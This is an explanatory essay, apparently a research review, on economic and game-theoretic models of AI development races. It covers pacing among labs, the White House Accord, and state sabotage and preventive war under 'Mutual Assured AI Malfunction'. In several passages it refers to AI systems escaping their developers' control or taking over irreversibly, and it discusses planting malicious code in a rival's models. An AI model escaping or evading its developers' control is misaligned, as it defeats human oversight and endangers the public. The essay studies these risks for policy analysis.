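Suppose trust, the probability the firm assigns to its rival being rational, is 8.3 percent and the average delay is 4 units. If the rival is rational, stopping on the agreed date is worth 10, while waiting to check is worth only 4.1 because a disaster may happen during the wait. Stopping on the agreed date therefore gains the firm 5.9. If the rival is the type that never stops, the firm loses 0.44 by stopping instead of racing. The expected gain from stopping on the agreed date, 0.083 × 5.9 = 0.49, exceeds the expected loss, 0.917 × 0.44 = 0.40, so the firm stops.

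If the delay falls to 2 units, waiting to check is worth 5.5, so the expected gain from stopping on the agreed date falls to 0.38. This is less than 0.40, so the firm waits. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops.

The next table applies the formulas to other delays.

| Average delay before a rival notices | Every equilibrium races if trust is below | Stopping first can pay if trust is above | Result at 8.3 percent trust |
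|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% | Both can stop together, or race |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% | Both race |
| 1 | 11% | 11% | Both race |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% | One may stop first |

At 8.3 percent trust, an agreed stop becomes impossible once the detection delay falls below about 2.3 units, but no firm is willing to stop first until the delay falls below about 0.56. Partial improvements in transparency can therefore do harm, but only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, as detection gets faster, firms become willing to stop first before an agreed stop becomes impossible.

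High trust does not guarantee a stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that two rational firms will race forever with probability at most (*ℓ*₀/*ℓ*)², where *ℓ* = *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds that a rival is rational and *ℓ*₀ is the odds at which stopping first begins to pay. With a delay of 0.5, this limit is 90 percent when trust (*p*) is 8.3 percent and 10 percent when trust is 21 percent.

These levels of trust look low because the example is so dangerous. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1 and the delay were 0.5, a firm would need 19 percent trust, rather than 7.9 percent, before it might stop first. Some trust is necessary however fast detection is. With a hazard of 1 and instant detection, every equilibrium is still a race if trust is below 4.7 percent.

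### Why danger can end this race but not a race to deploy first

In one model, a high enough hazard gives both firms a reason to stop, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* the harm from a disaster cancels out of each side's decision, and both deploy anyway. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when one side holds back.

The preemption game ends with the first deployment, and a state that waits cannot prevent its rival from deploying. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can change what its rival does next. If the rival sees the stop and stops too, the danger ends and both keep the profits from their existing technology.

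In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard also cancels out of a firm's decision if its rival never stops, because the firm faces the same hazard whether or not it stops itself. Its choice affects only its own profits, so it prefers 1.18 from racing to 0.74 from stopping. The tied firm in the pacing model is in the same position if its rival always races.

The preemption result concerns how much harm a disaster does, whereas Fudenberg and Koh fix that loss at all future profits and vary the probability of a disaster. That probability also affects the decision in the preemption game.

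The better model for AI may depend on the stage of the race. Companies that release a new model every few months can watch each other and adjust, as in the models of Fudenberg and Koh. If one last step would give the first developer to take it a decisive advantage, its rivals might have no time to respond, and the preemption game would fit better.

### If the danger remains after everyone stops

A stop removes all danger in *Racing to Ruin*, but systems that companies have already built may remain dangerous. If the hazard stayed at the level it had reached, stopping would only prevent it from rising further. Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm would then stop only when its growth in profits from continuing had fallen to

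*h*′/(*r* + *h*)

where *h*′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. A hazard that is severe but constant would not stop the race at all. Raising it by the same amount at every level of technology would even prolong the race, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have less to protect.

In the earlier example with the shared prize, the hazard always rises at 40 percent of its current level, so this expression can never exceed 0.4. Tied firms gain 0.8 from continuing, so they would never reach the point where both stop.

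In the pacing model, too, a danger continues during a pause, but the safety threshold eventually catches up and removes it. Gan separates the danger of having a system in use from the danger of training a stronger one, and the two papers together cover both. Gan's main scenario gives them equal weight.

### Two firms and a given rate of safety progress

Both papers model only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh argue that their upper bound on the frontier also holds for more firms if all can see each other, because each firm that stopped would lead another to stop. Trust is harder to extend to more firms. If four rivals are each independently 90 percent likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is only 66 percent.

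The labs' ability to respond to each other also matters. In Gan's model, each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capabilities research, so it can't make its restraint depend on what the others do later. When one lab adopts the lower share that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only part of the way, which achieves much less than a common rule.

In the pacing model, safety progress comes from outside the firms and continues at the same rate whatever they do. Real companies do much of the safety research themselves, and could speed it up by moving staff and chips from capabilities work. Safety research could also slow down during a pause if researchers need stronger models to study. Gan allows safety research to become more or less productive as models improve, but keeps its productivity constant in the main calculations.

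Both firms in the pacing model also know exactly where the safety threshold is. In practice they could disagree about it, and a firm that believed it was pacing might appear to its rival to be racing. The rival might then race in response, even though neither had meant to break the arrangement. An evaluator who reported only capabilities would not solve this problem, because the firms would also need a shared measure of safety.

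Finally, the owners of each firm might value their own lives or fear for other people. If they therefore counted a disaster as a loss of ten times the firm's annual profit at the time, on top of its future profits, joint pacing would become as good as joint racing at a hazard of 2.5 percent a year instead of 5 percent.

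## How do the prize and the number of competitors affect the speed of the race?

Fudenberg and Koh show when two firms could slow down together, but not how much competition speeds them up. Gan calculates this for an illustrative scenario in which three labs race from AI that automates the engineering work in machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of a disaster on the way. If a common rule set the pace that maximised their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of disaster would be about 6 percent.

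Each lab always gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, chooses a fixed share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Racing labs put 50 percent into capabilities research. Better models speed up this research, so a racing lab takes 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in those last 3 months.

Delay lowers the hazard at every later stage because safety knowledge builds up each month, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous. At the racing pace, an extra month lowers the total hazard by about 0.11 through learning and raises it by about 0.03 through longer exposure. Gan calls the net reduction the value of a month. It is 8.3 percent at this pace and shrinks as the labs slow down. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and even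 a common rule would not slow them.

### What a month of delay costs a lab

Suppose three labs each have a business worth 1, which they keep if there is no disaster, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. At equal speed, each has a one in three chance of the prize, so its stake (the business plus the expected prize) is worth 2. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35.0 percent, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its stake. The lab also gets its money a month sooner, which is worth another 0.25 percent. A month of delay therefore reduces the value of its stake by 2.75 percent.

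When one lab slows down by a month, the total hazard falls by only a third of the value of a month, because the other two labs are as dangerous as before. The lab loses 2.75 percent by delaying alone, so it accepts the delay only if the value of a month is above 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percent. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together, so the total hazard falls by the full value of a month. No lab falls behind, and each loses only 0.25 percent from the delay.

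In general, a racing lab stops slowing down when the value of a month falls to

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. The contest sensitivity, *κ*, measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The first term would be just *r* if each lab counted all the hazard it adds. The second comes from the prize.

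The next table shows the effect of removing each of these two forces, and then both. The 37 months in the second row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Labs stop slowing when a month is worth | Research share | Duration | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds, but still competes for the prize | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
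| Speed does not affect who wins the prize, but each lab counts a third of the hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first start counting all the hazard they add, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

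The order in which the two forces are removed matters because their effects multiply. The contest makes a lab lose 11 times as much from a month of delay, and because the lab counts only a third of the hazard, it needs three times the reduction in hazard to accept that delay. Removing either force slows the labs a great deal, so whichever is removed first appears to explain most of the gap. The average is therefore a fairer summary than the 91 percent.

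The 69-month result also depends on computing power doubling every six months, whatever the labs do. By the end, each lab has almost 3,000 times as much computing power as it started with, so the 0.06 percent it devotes to research is more than its entire original stock. If computing power had stopped growing at the start, labs devoting the same share to research would have taken more than 70 years to finish the race.

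### Where the numbers come from

Most of the inputs come from a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation published in August 2026. The group, which forecasts AI progress, gave its figures "for the sake of example". It assumed three leading companies, a period lasting 18 months at full speed, and a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover at that speed. The chance would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that cap as equivalent to a 12-month pause and uses this to work out how much safety research helps.

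Gan fits the contest sensitivity to an assumed research share of 50 percent, so the first row of the table is an assumption and only the other rows are results. The importance of the prize is also partly assumed. Discounting and the shared hazard account for a threshold of 0.75 percent, and Gan's fit assigns the rest, up to 8.25 percent, to the prize.

The prize accounts for less of the difference in risk when the technology is less dangerous. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The contest for the prize accounts for 69 percent of that difference if Gan removes the contest first and 20 percent if Gan removes it second, with an average of 44 percent.

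If the chance of disaster is below about 12 percent, no value of contest sensitivity fits. The value of a month at 50 percent research is then less than 0.75 percent, so labs would put more than half their computing power into research even if moving faster did not improve their chance of winning the prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed race, which would probably be more dangerous. But anyone who thinks a full-speed race carries a 10 percent risk can explain why labs race without referring to the prize.

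The fit also fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed. The same danger is then spread over fewer months, so hurrying reduces exposure more. A lab whose rivals put 50 percent of their computing power into research would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could. A period this short is plausible, since the median forecasts Gan cites range from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps the original contest sensitivity instead of refitting it, labs put 95 percent of their computing power into research when the period lasts 9 or 12 months. Removing the contest first still closes at least 91 percent of the gap.

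The fit can also fail if we assume that a safety regime leaves the risk above about 49 percent, or that more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having models in use and the rest from training stronger ones.

A 69-month period may also be too long for US labs acting without China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. If a common rule could delay the labs by at most 12 months, the best research share in Gan's model would be 7.7 percent, and the chance of disaster would still be 47 percent.

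### A larger prize or more labs

In the next table, either the prize or the number of labs changes, while contest sensitivity stays at Gan's value. The prize is given as a multiple of the value of one lab's existing business.

| Labs | Prize | Research share | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8% | 49% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 9 | 95% | 81% |
| 2 | 3 | 11% | 53% |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 81% |

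A windfall clause, such as the one Bova and colleagues model, would work like a smaller prize. Adding a lab speeds up the others because each lab then takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it adds and can take the prize from one more rival.

The table assumes that four labs together are no more dangerous than two if they all go at the same speed. If each lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan calculates, which cover up to five labs.

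Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make the race more dangerous, but for a different reason. Each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power, whereas their model fixes the industry's total resources and lets each firm divide its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

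They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would suffer as much from a disaster as one that stays in, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning leads to early deployment in the preemption game.

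Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes a disaster less likely if the number of firms is below the critical number and more likely if it is above. A plausible reason is that firms that expect to gain from AGI have something to protect, so they spend part of the extra money on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore make a disaster more likely in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The three economists also see a case for a publicly funded AGI project that puts safety first, because it could lead private firms to be more careful.

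### Cheaper computing power

Governments can also influence the race through the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Higher performance can make a system harder to keep safe.

If all firms are alike, a higher price makes a disaster less likely when

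*θ* > *α*/*β*

Here *α* is the percentage gain in safety from spending 1 percent more computing power on safety, and *β* is the same for performance. A 1 percent gain in performance lowers safety by *θ* percent. Safety is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a level of 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one.

Suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and that a fall in the price of chips leads a firm to double what it spends on both safety and performance. If *θ* is 2, a safety level of 4 falls to 2.8, and the chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 80 to 74 percent. If *θ* is 0.5, the safety level rises to 4.8 and the chance to 83 percent. Whether cheaper chips make a disaster more likely therefore depends on how quickly the safety problem grows with performance. Jensen and colleagues mention one experiment in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved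 similarly with size, but that is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

A subsidy for one firm can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on its size. When *θ* is not too low, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely, because the firm puts more into performance. A very large one makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the firm can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the prize is fixed. A firm that also valued better performance for its own sake might keep pursuing it even without rivals.

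Subsidising the more careful firm can also backfire. The less careful firm cuts safety to keep up, and the careful firm may not be able to make up for that. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the careful firm is reliably better only if its rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve, and only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. If the firms differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried firm is often better, because a lead reduces the pressure on it to cut safety, and the more worried firm gives up less safety when it falls behind.

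Jensen and colleagues did not prove these results. They solved the model numerically for many combinations of inputs and checked that each claim held.

### One lab's restraint and open publication

If one lab in Gan's model cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the level under the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. A pledge by all three labs to keep the common pace would not hold either, because each lab would gain by speeding up and its rivals, whose shares are fixed, could not respond.

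Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm. If it can credibly commit to more safety, they expect its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the prize. When one lab slows, its rivals become more likely to win. If the prize is more than three times the value of a lab's existing business, they become more cautious because they have more to lose. If it is smaller, they speed up. (The multiple of three applies to three labs, and it rises to eight for four.)

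Gan finds that labs would slow to the common pace without any speed limit if each published all its capability findings immediately. All three would then advance together, so no lab could get ahead. If one lab cut its research by an amount that would delay it by a month in a race, it would now delay all three by about a third of a month. The lab's benefit and loss from waiting would both be about a third of what they would be for a full month, so it would choose the same pace as under the common rule.

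In practice, labs could publish findings late or keep some research private, and either would bring back part of the contest. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. Gan considers only the danger that AI systems escape their developers' control. Publishing everything might also help people misuse AI, and that harm would have to be weighed against the benefit of a slower race.

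### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models through internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it and does not name the auditors.

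The accord also sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race because each lab still gains as much by speeding up. Audits could make the race safer if they led labs to do more safety research, but labs would offset some of that safety by going faster. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would put all their remaining computing power into capabilities research, and the chance of disaster would fall only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

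This conclusion follows partly from Gan's assumption that audits can only change how much safety research labs do or how productive that research is. A real auditor might find a serious problem and persuade the board committee to halt a training run, which would slow that lab down. Whether this happens depends on how independent and competent the auditors are.

In late October, the accord was still voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by early February 2027. In November, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised what the headline called a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, and the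 company would benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

### Could an agreed slowdown protect profits?

Leading companies that agree to slow down might be protecting their profits as well as the public. Gan's common rule is the pace that maximises the labs' combined payoff, as a cartel would. Labs might want such an agreement even if there were no disaster to avoid. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI as a race in which the winner takes most of the market and firms invest more than the benefits to society justify. Such firms could save money by agreeing to invest less.

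Smaller competitors already have reason to worry about being left out. They complained after the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies to discuss regulating frontier models (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, August 2026). The accord's signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites Crowell & Moring's concern that such meetings may raise antitrust problems.

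One reply is that a slowdown in research differs from an ordinary cartel, which raises prices by selling less. Under Gan's common rule, the share of computing power serving customers rises from 45 to about 95 percent. Customers would get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model has no prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain overall. Gan therefore separates agreements about the pace of research and safety from agreements about prices or output. US guidance already allows regulators to weigh the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition.

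OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should set the pace of AI development, not any one lab or company. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that a firm can sincerely want common rules out of self-interest, because such rules relieve the pressure to cut safety. A firm's support for regulation therefore does not show whether the regulation would benefit the public.

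The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could require frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, with outside auditors checking compliance. Because the government would set the shares, companies could not choose a pace that suited only them. But if every company had to meet the same percentages, the one with the most chips would stay ahead. A new lab with few customers would also struggle to meet the 70 percent minimum, so the rule could keep new competitors out unless it exempted labs well behind the frontier.

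## How does the threat of sabotage or war change the decision to race?

The labs in Gan's model, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's, can respond to a rival only by changing their own speed. States can also hack a foreign data centre, hire criminals to cut its cables or even go to war. A state deciding whether to race therefore has to guess what its rivals would do to stop it. In the first example of this kind, that guess was a fixed probability, *q*, but a rival state chooses whether to attack by weighing its own gains and losses.

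### How likely is an attack?

A rival attacks a project only if it notices the project, judges it threatening, has a way to stop it, and finds stopping it worth the retaliation. The probability of an attack, *q*, is the product of the probabilities of these four conditions, each calculated given that the earlier ones hold.

Suppose the rival has a 90 percent chance of noticing the project, a 70 percent chance of judging it threatening, a 60 percent chance of having a way to stop it, and a 50 percent chance of deciding that stopping it is worth the retaliation. Then *q* is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 19 percent.

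Let winning the race be worth 100, with a 60 percent chance of success and a direct cost of 10. An attack takes away the prize and costs the racing state another 60. Racing is then worth

(1 − *q*) × 60 − 60*q* − 10 = 50 − 120*q*

which is 27 when *q* is 19 percent. If restraint is worth 20, the state races. If the rival had less fear of retaliation, so that the last of the four probabilities was 90 percent, *q* would be 34 percent. Racing would be worth only 9, and the state would hold back.

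That last probability describes the racing state's uncertainty about its rival. If the project has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the rival would lose *L* if it did, then stopping it is worth *pL* to the rival. The rival attacks if *pL* is more than *K*, its expected loss from retaliation.

A state can lose by improving its project's chance of success, *p*. Suppose *L* is 100 and *K* is 70. If *p* is 0.6, stopping the project is worth 60 to the rival. That is less than *K*, so the rival does not attack, and the project is worth 50 to the racing state. If *p* is 0.8, stopping the project is worth 80 to the rival, which attacks if it can. The project is then worth only 17 to the racing state, because there is a 38 percent chance that the rival notices it, judges it threatening and has a way to stop it.

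A state has more reason to attack if it can hide its role. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that everyone would notice a large missile strike, but a state might hide its part in a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. If the rival in the example thought its victim had only an 80 percent chance of identifying it, its expected loss from retaliation would fall from 70 to 56, and it would attack the less promising project too.

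In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney multiplies a similar chain of probabilities for China's response to a US project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone had ASI. He then gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay the project by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the US would back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

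The first two steps alone give 42 percent, which is the closest equivalent to *q* because the third step is about how the US reacts. These are one researcher's estimates, and Delaney notes that the steps affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects the US to escalate. If the chances of an attack and of the US backing down were both 40 percent instead of 60, the product of all three steps would fall to 11 percent.

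### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

War destroys resources, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. Each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, which it may misrepresent to get a better deal. States also cannot always commit to keeping a bargain. This commitment problem can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects its rival to become stronger.

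Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and war would reduce each state's expected payoff by 0.10. The declining state would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 20 percent chance after its rival has developed advanced AI. Fighting now is worth 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 to the declining state. Fighting later would be worth 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, so its rival would then have to offer only 0.10 to avoid a war. The declining state attacks now because a later settlement may leave it with only 0.10.

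War now is worth 0.30 to the rising state, so both states would prefer to war a lasting settlement that gave the declining state between 0.50 and 0.70. The declining state rejects such a settlement because the rising state could break it once it was stronger.

A binding guarantee would solve the problem, even if it was not certain to hold. If the rising state promised a share of 0.60, the declining state would accept as long as it thought the promise was at least 80 percent likely to hold.

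A concession now can also prevent war if enough of the prize is available before the balance of power shifts. Suppose the prize is worth 1, with half its value available before the shift and half after, and the winner of a war now would keep both halves. Without a war, the declining state expects to get a tenth of the second half, worth 0.05, so it needs another 0.45 from the first half to match the 0.5 it expects from fighting. The rising state can therefore prevent war by conceding 90 percent of the first half.

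If only a quarter of the value comes before the shift, no immediate concession is enough. Even if the declining state received all of that quarter, its total would be only about 0.33. Leaders who expect superintelligence to bring explosive growth are in this position because they think most of the value lies in the future.

Peace is easier to keep when war would be more destructive. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.40 instead of 0.10, fighting now would be worth only 0.20 to the declining state. Giving up 80 percent of that first quarter would then be enough to prevent war.

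Guarantees are especially hard to enforce in a race to superintelligence. A state that breaks a treaty normally risks sanctions and lost trade, but nobody could punish a state with overwhelming military superiority. Delaney suggests that the US could design AI systems that would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a system without this safeguard. He doubts that the US would restrict itself that much. Governments can also try to show that their aims are benign, but promises alone are easy to make. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that advanced AI could itself help states make binding commitments.

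Private information could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. If each state thought it had a 70 percent chance of winning, each would demand at least 0.60 of the prize, and no division could satisfy both.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

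Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could deter states from racing. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, for example by secretly degrading training runs or physically damaging data centres. They claim that MAIM is already the default and that governments should make it more stable.

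The threat of sabotage could change the race between two countries described earlier. With a 10 percent chance of disaster, racing alone was worth 83 and mutual restraint 60, so the countries were in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that sabotage brings the racing country back level with its rival and does damage worth 20, leaving it with 40. If the chance of sabotage is *q*, racing alone is worth 83 − 43*q*. Once *q* is above about 53 percent, a country does better to hold back if the other does.

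Mutual racing can also remain an equilibrium. A country whose rival races can now hold back and sabotage the rival instead of racing too. But even if sabotage carried no penalty, this would be the better choice only if the sabotage were more than 82 percent likely to succeed. Over a wide range of success probabilities, the threat of sabotage therefore creates an assurance game, in which each country holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

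Deterrence works only if states can see each other's projects, know which projects would provoke sabotage, have workable ways to stop them, and can keep the conflict from escalating. Delaney collects objections to these claims along with possible replies, drawing partly on Hendrycks and Khoja's response to critics.

Satellites can show a data centre's size but not which algorithms it runs. Delaney expects China to learn a good deal through espionage, because US projects probably won't be secure enough to prevent it. But predicting how a project will affect the balance of power is harder than knowing what it is doing, and a sudden breakthrough could surprise even a well-informed rival. He also says that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

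There is also no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable to rivals. A state could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seems worth a fight. One reply is that uncertainty about the threshold can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. A rival can also show its limits by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage.

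It is less clear whether sabotage would work. The US could move its data centres underground or spread training across many sites. But computing power is now concentrated in relatively few places, and China might catch up while the US moved it. China could also plant malicious code in US systems, or claim that it had, so that the US no longer trusted its own models with military tasks.

*Agreements Have a Clock* suggests comparing how long sabotage stops the leader with how long the follower needs to catch up. Sabotage that stops the leader for six months removes its advantage if the follower can catch up in that time, but not if the follower needs two years.

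*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible, because neither country has the means to carry it out short of nuclear weapons. Delaney's list of possible attacks ranges from hacking to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across much of the US. He thinks China is much less likely to use the more extreme methods, which are the most certain to stop a project.

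Even milder methods of sabotage could lead to escalation. The data centres that train AI also support the economy and the armed forces, so the US might see an attack on them as more hostile than China intended. The counterargument is that starting with small attacks leaves time to negotiate, and that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI development. The US public also cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining dominance. But US hawks might see backing down as a sign of weakness.

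Even if MAIM worked, it might not be desirable. Delaney compares a slowdown under threat of sabotage with an unopposed US race and with a nuclear war. Suppose the chance of keeping superintelligence under control is 60 percent in a race and 90 percent after a slowdown. Suppose a future that the US dominates is worth 1 to the US, a future shared with China is worth 0.8, and a nuclear war or a loss of control is worth 0. A peaceful slowdown is worth 0.72 and the race is worth 0.60, so MAIM is better only if its risk of nuclear war is below 17 percent. Four rounds of sabotage, each with a 5 percent risk of nuclear war, would together exceed that limit.

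Supporters of MAIM have reasons to leave projects somewhat exposed. Delaney notes that they might put data centres far from cities and military sites, and avoid the strictest cybersecurity so that rivals could monitor and disrupt projects without firing missiles. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal the models.

### What if restraint does not prevent sabotage?

Deterrence works only if a state can avoid sabotage by holding back. Neither state can do so in the first game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). The US and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each sabotages the other.

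The state in this section's first example held back when *q* was 34 percent, because restraint was worth 20 and racing only 9. Suppose its rival is just as likely to sabotage it if it holds back, and that sabotage again leaves it with a payoff of −60. Restraint is then worth −7, less than the 9 from racing, so the state races.

Root then adds repeated rounds of play, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, and preemptive strikes. (A state strikes preemptively when it thinks an attack is imminent, and starts a preventive war when it fears what its rival could do later.) Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

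The finding about repeated play seems to contradict the earlier RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which the threat of retaliation in later rounds helped keep both countries careful. The two results could be compatible, because the threat in the RAND model was weaker when the game was likely to end soon, and a wonder weapon might end it.

In the last version, Root includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, systems that pursue the wrong goals and the spread of AGI to more actors. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation on stopping the spread of AGI. As in Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough shared loss can outweigh the gain from competing.

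### What makes a preventive attack more likely?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly already has a military advantage and has seen what AGI can do, while a state trying to prevent one has to risk war on the basis of a forecast.

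Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes from the RAND edition in his newsletter (Clark, *Import AI 430*, 2025). Most of them correspond to terms in the bargaining example:

- The expected shift in the balance of power. In the example, the declining state's chance of victory fell from 60 to 20 percent. A larger or faster fall gives it more reason to attack.
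- The effectiveness of each way of attacking. The war in the example settled the dispute permanently, but an attack that destroyed one data centre might only postpone the shift.
- The cost of each way of attacking, including retaliation.
- How inevitable conflict with the rival seems. A state that expects a stronger rival to leave it alone has little reason to attack. In the example, the declining state attacked if it thought there was more than a 20 percent chance that its rival would break its promise.

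According to the RAND edition, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, states may believe they have time to catch up.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders need to know how powerful AI may become, but those who take this seriously may be more willing to attack. Warning them about loss of control might not make them less willing. A higher risk of losing control makes winning less attractive to the state that races. But a rival would lose its power either to the winning state or to an AI that nobody controls, so it has as much reason as before to stop the project.

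One remedy in the RAND edition is to make AI infrastructure harder to destroy by building spare data centres, dispersing them and protecting them better. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the US to prepare for a range of outcomes and avoid strategic disaster, however fast AI advances.

This advice conflicts with MAIM, which requires projects to remain vulnerable. Suppose, in the first example, protection halves the rival's chance of having a way to stop the project, from 60 to 30 percent. If *q* was 34 percent, it falls to 17 percent, and the value of racing rises from 9 to 30. An attack becomes less likely, but a state that would have held back now races. The rival might also attack before the protection is complete, for the same reason that a declining state attacks before it falls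 behind.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack. A state can protect its data centres, threaten retaliation, or make peace more attractive by offering reassurance and rewards, such as openness about its work or shared technology. Rewards do not encourage a race the way protection can, because they give the rival a stake in what the project produces.

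Mueller also questions whether China would want to stop a US project. It might prefer to let the US make the breakthrough, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would damage research that China hoped to benefit from.

### Is coming first worth as much as leaders think?

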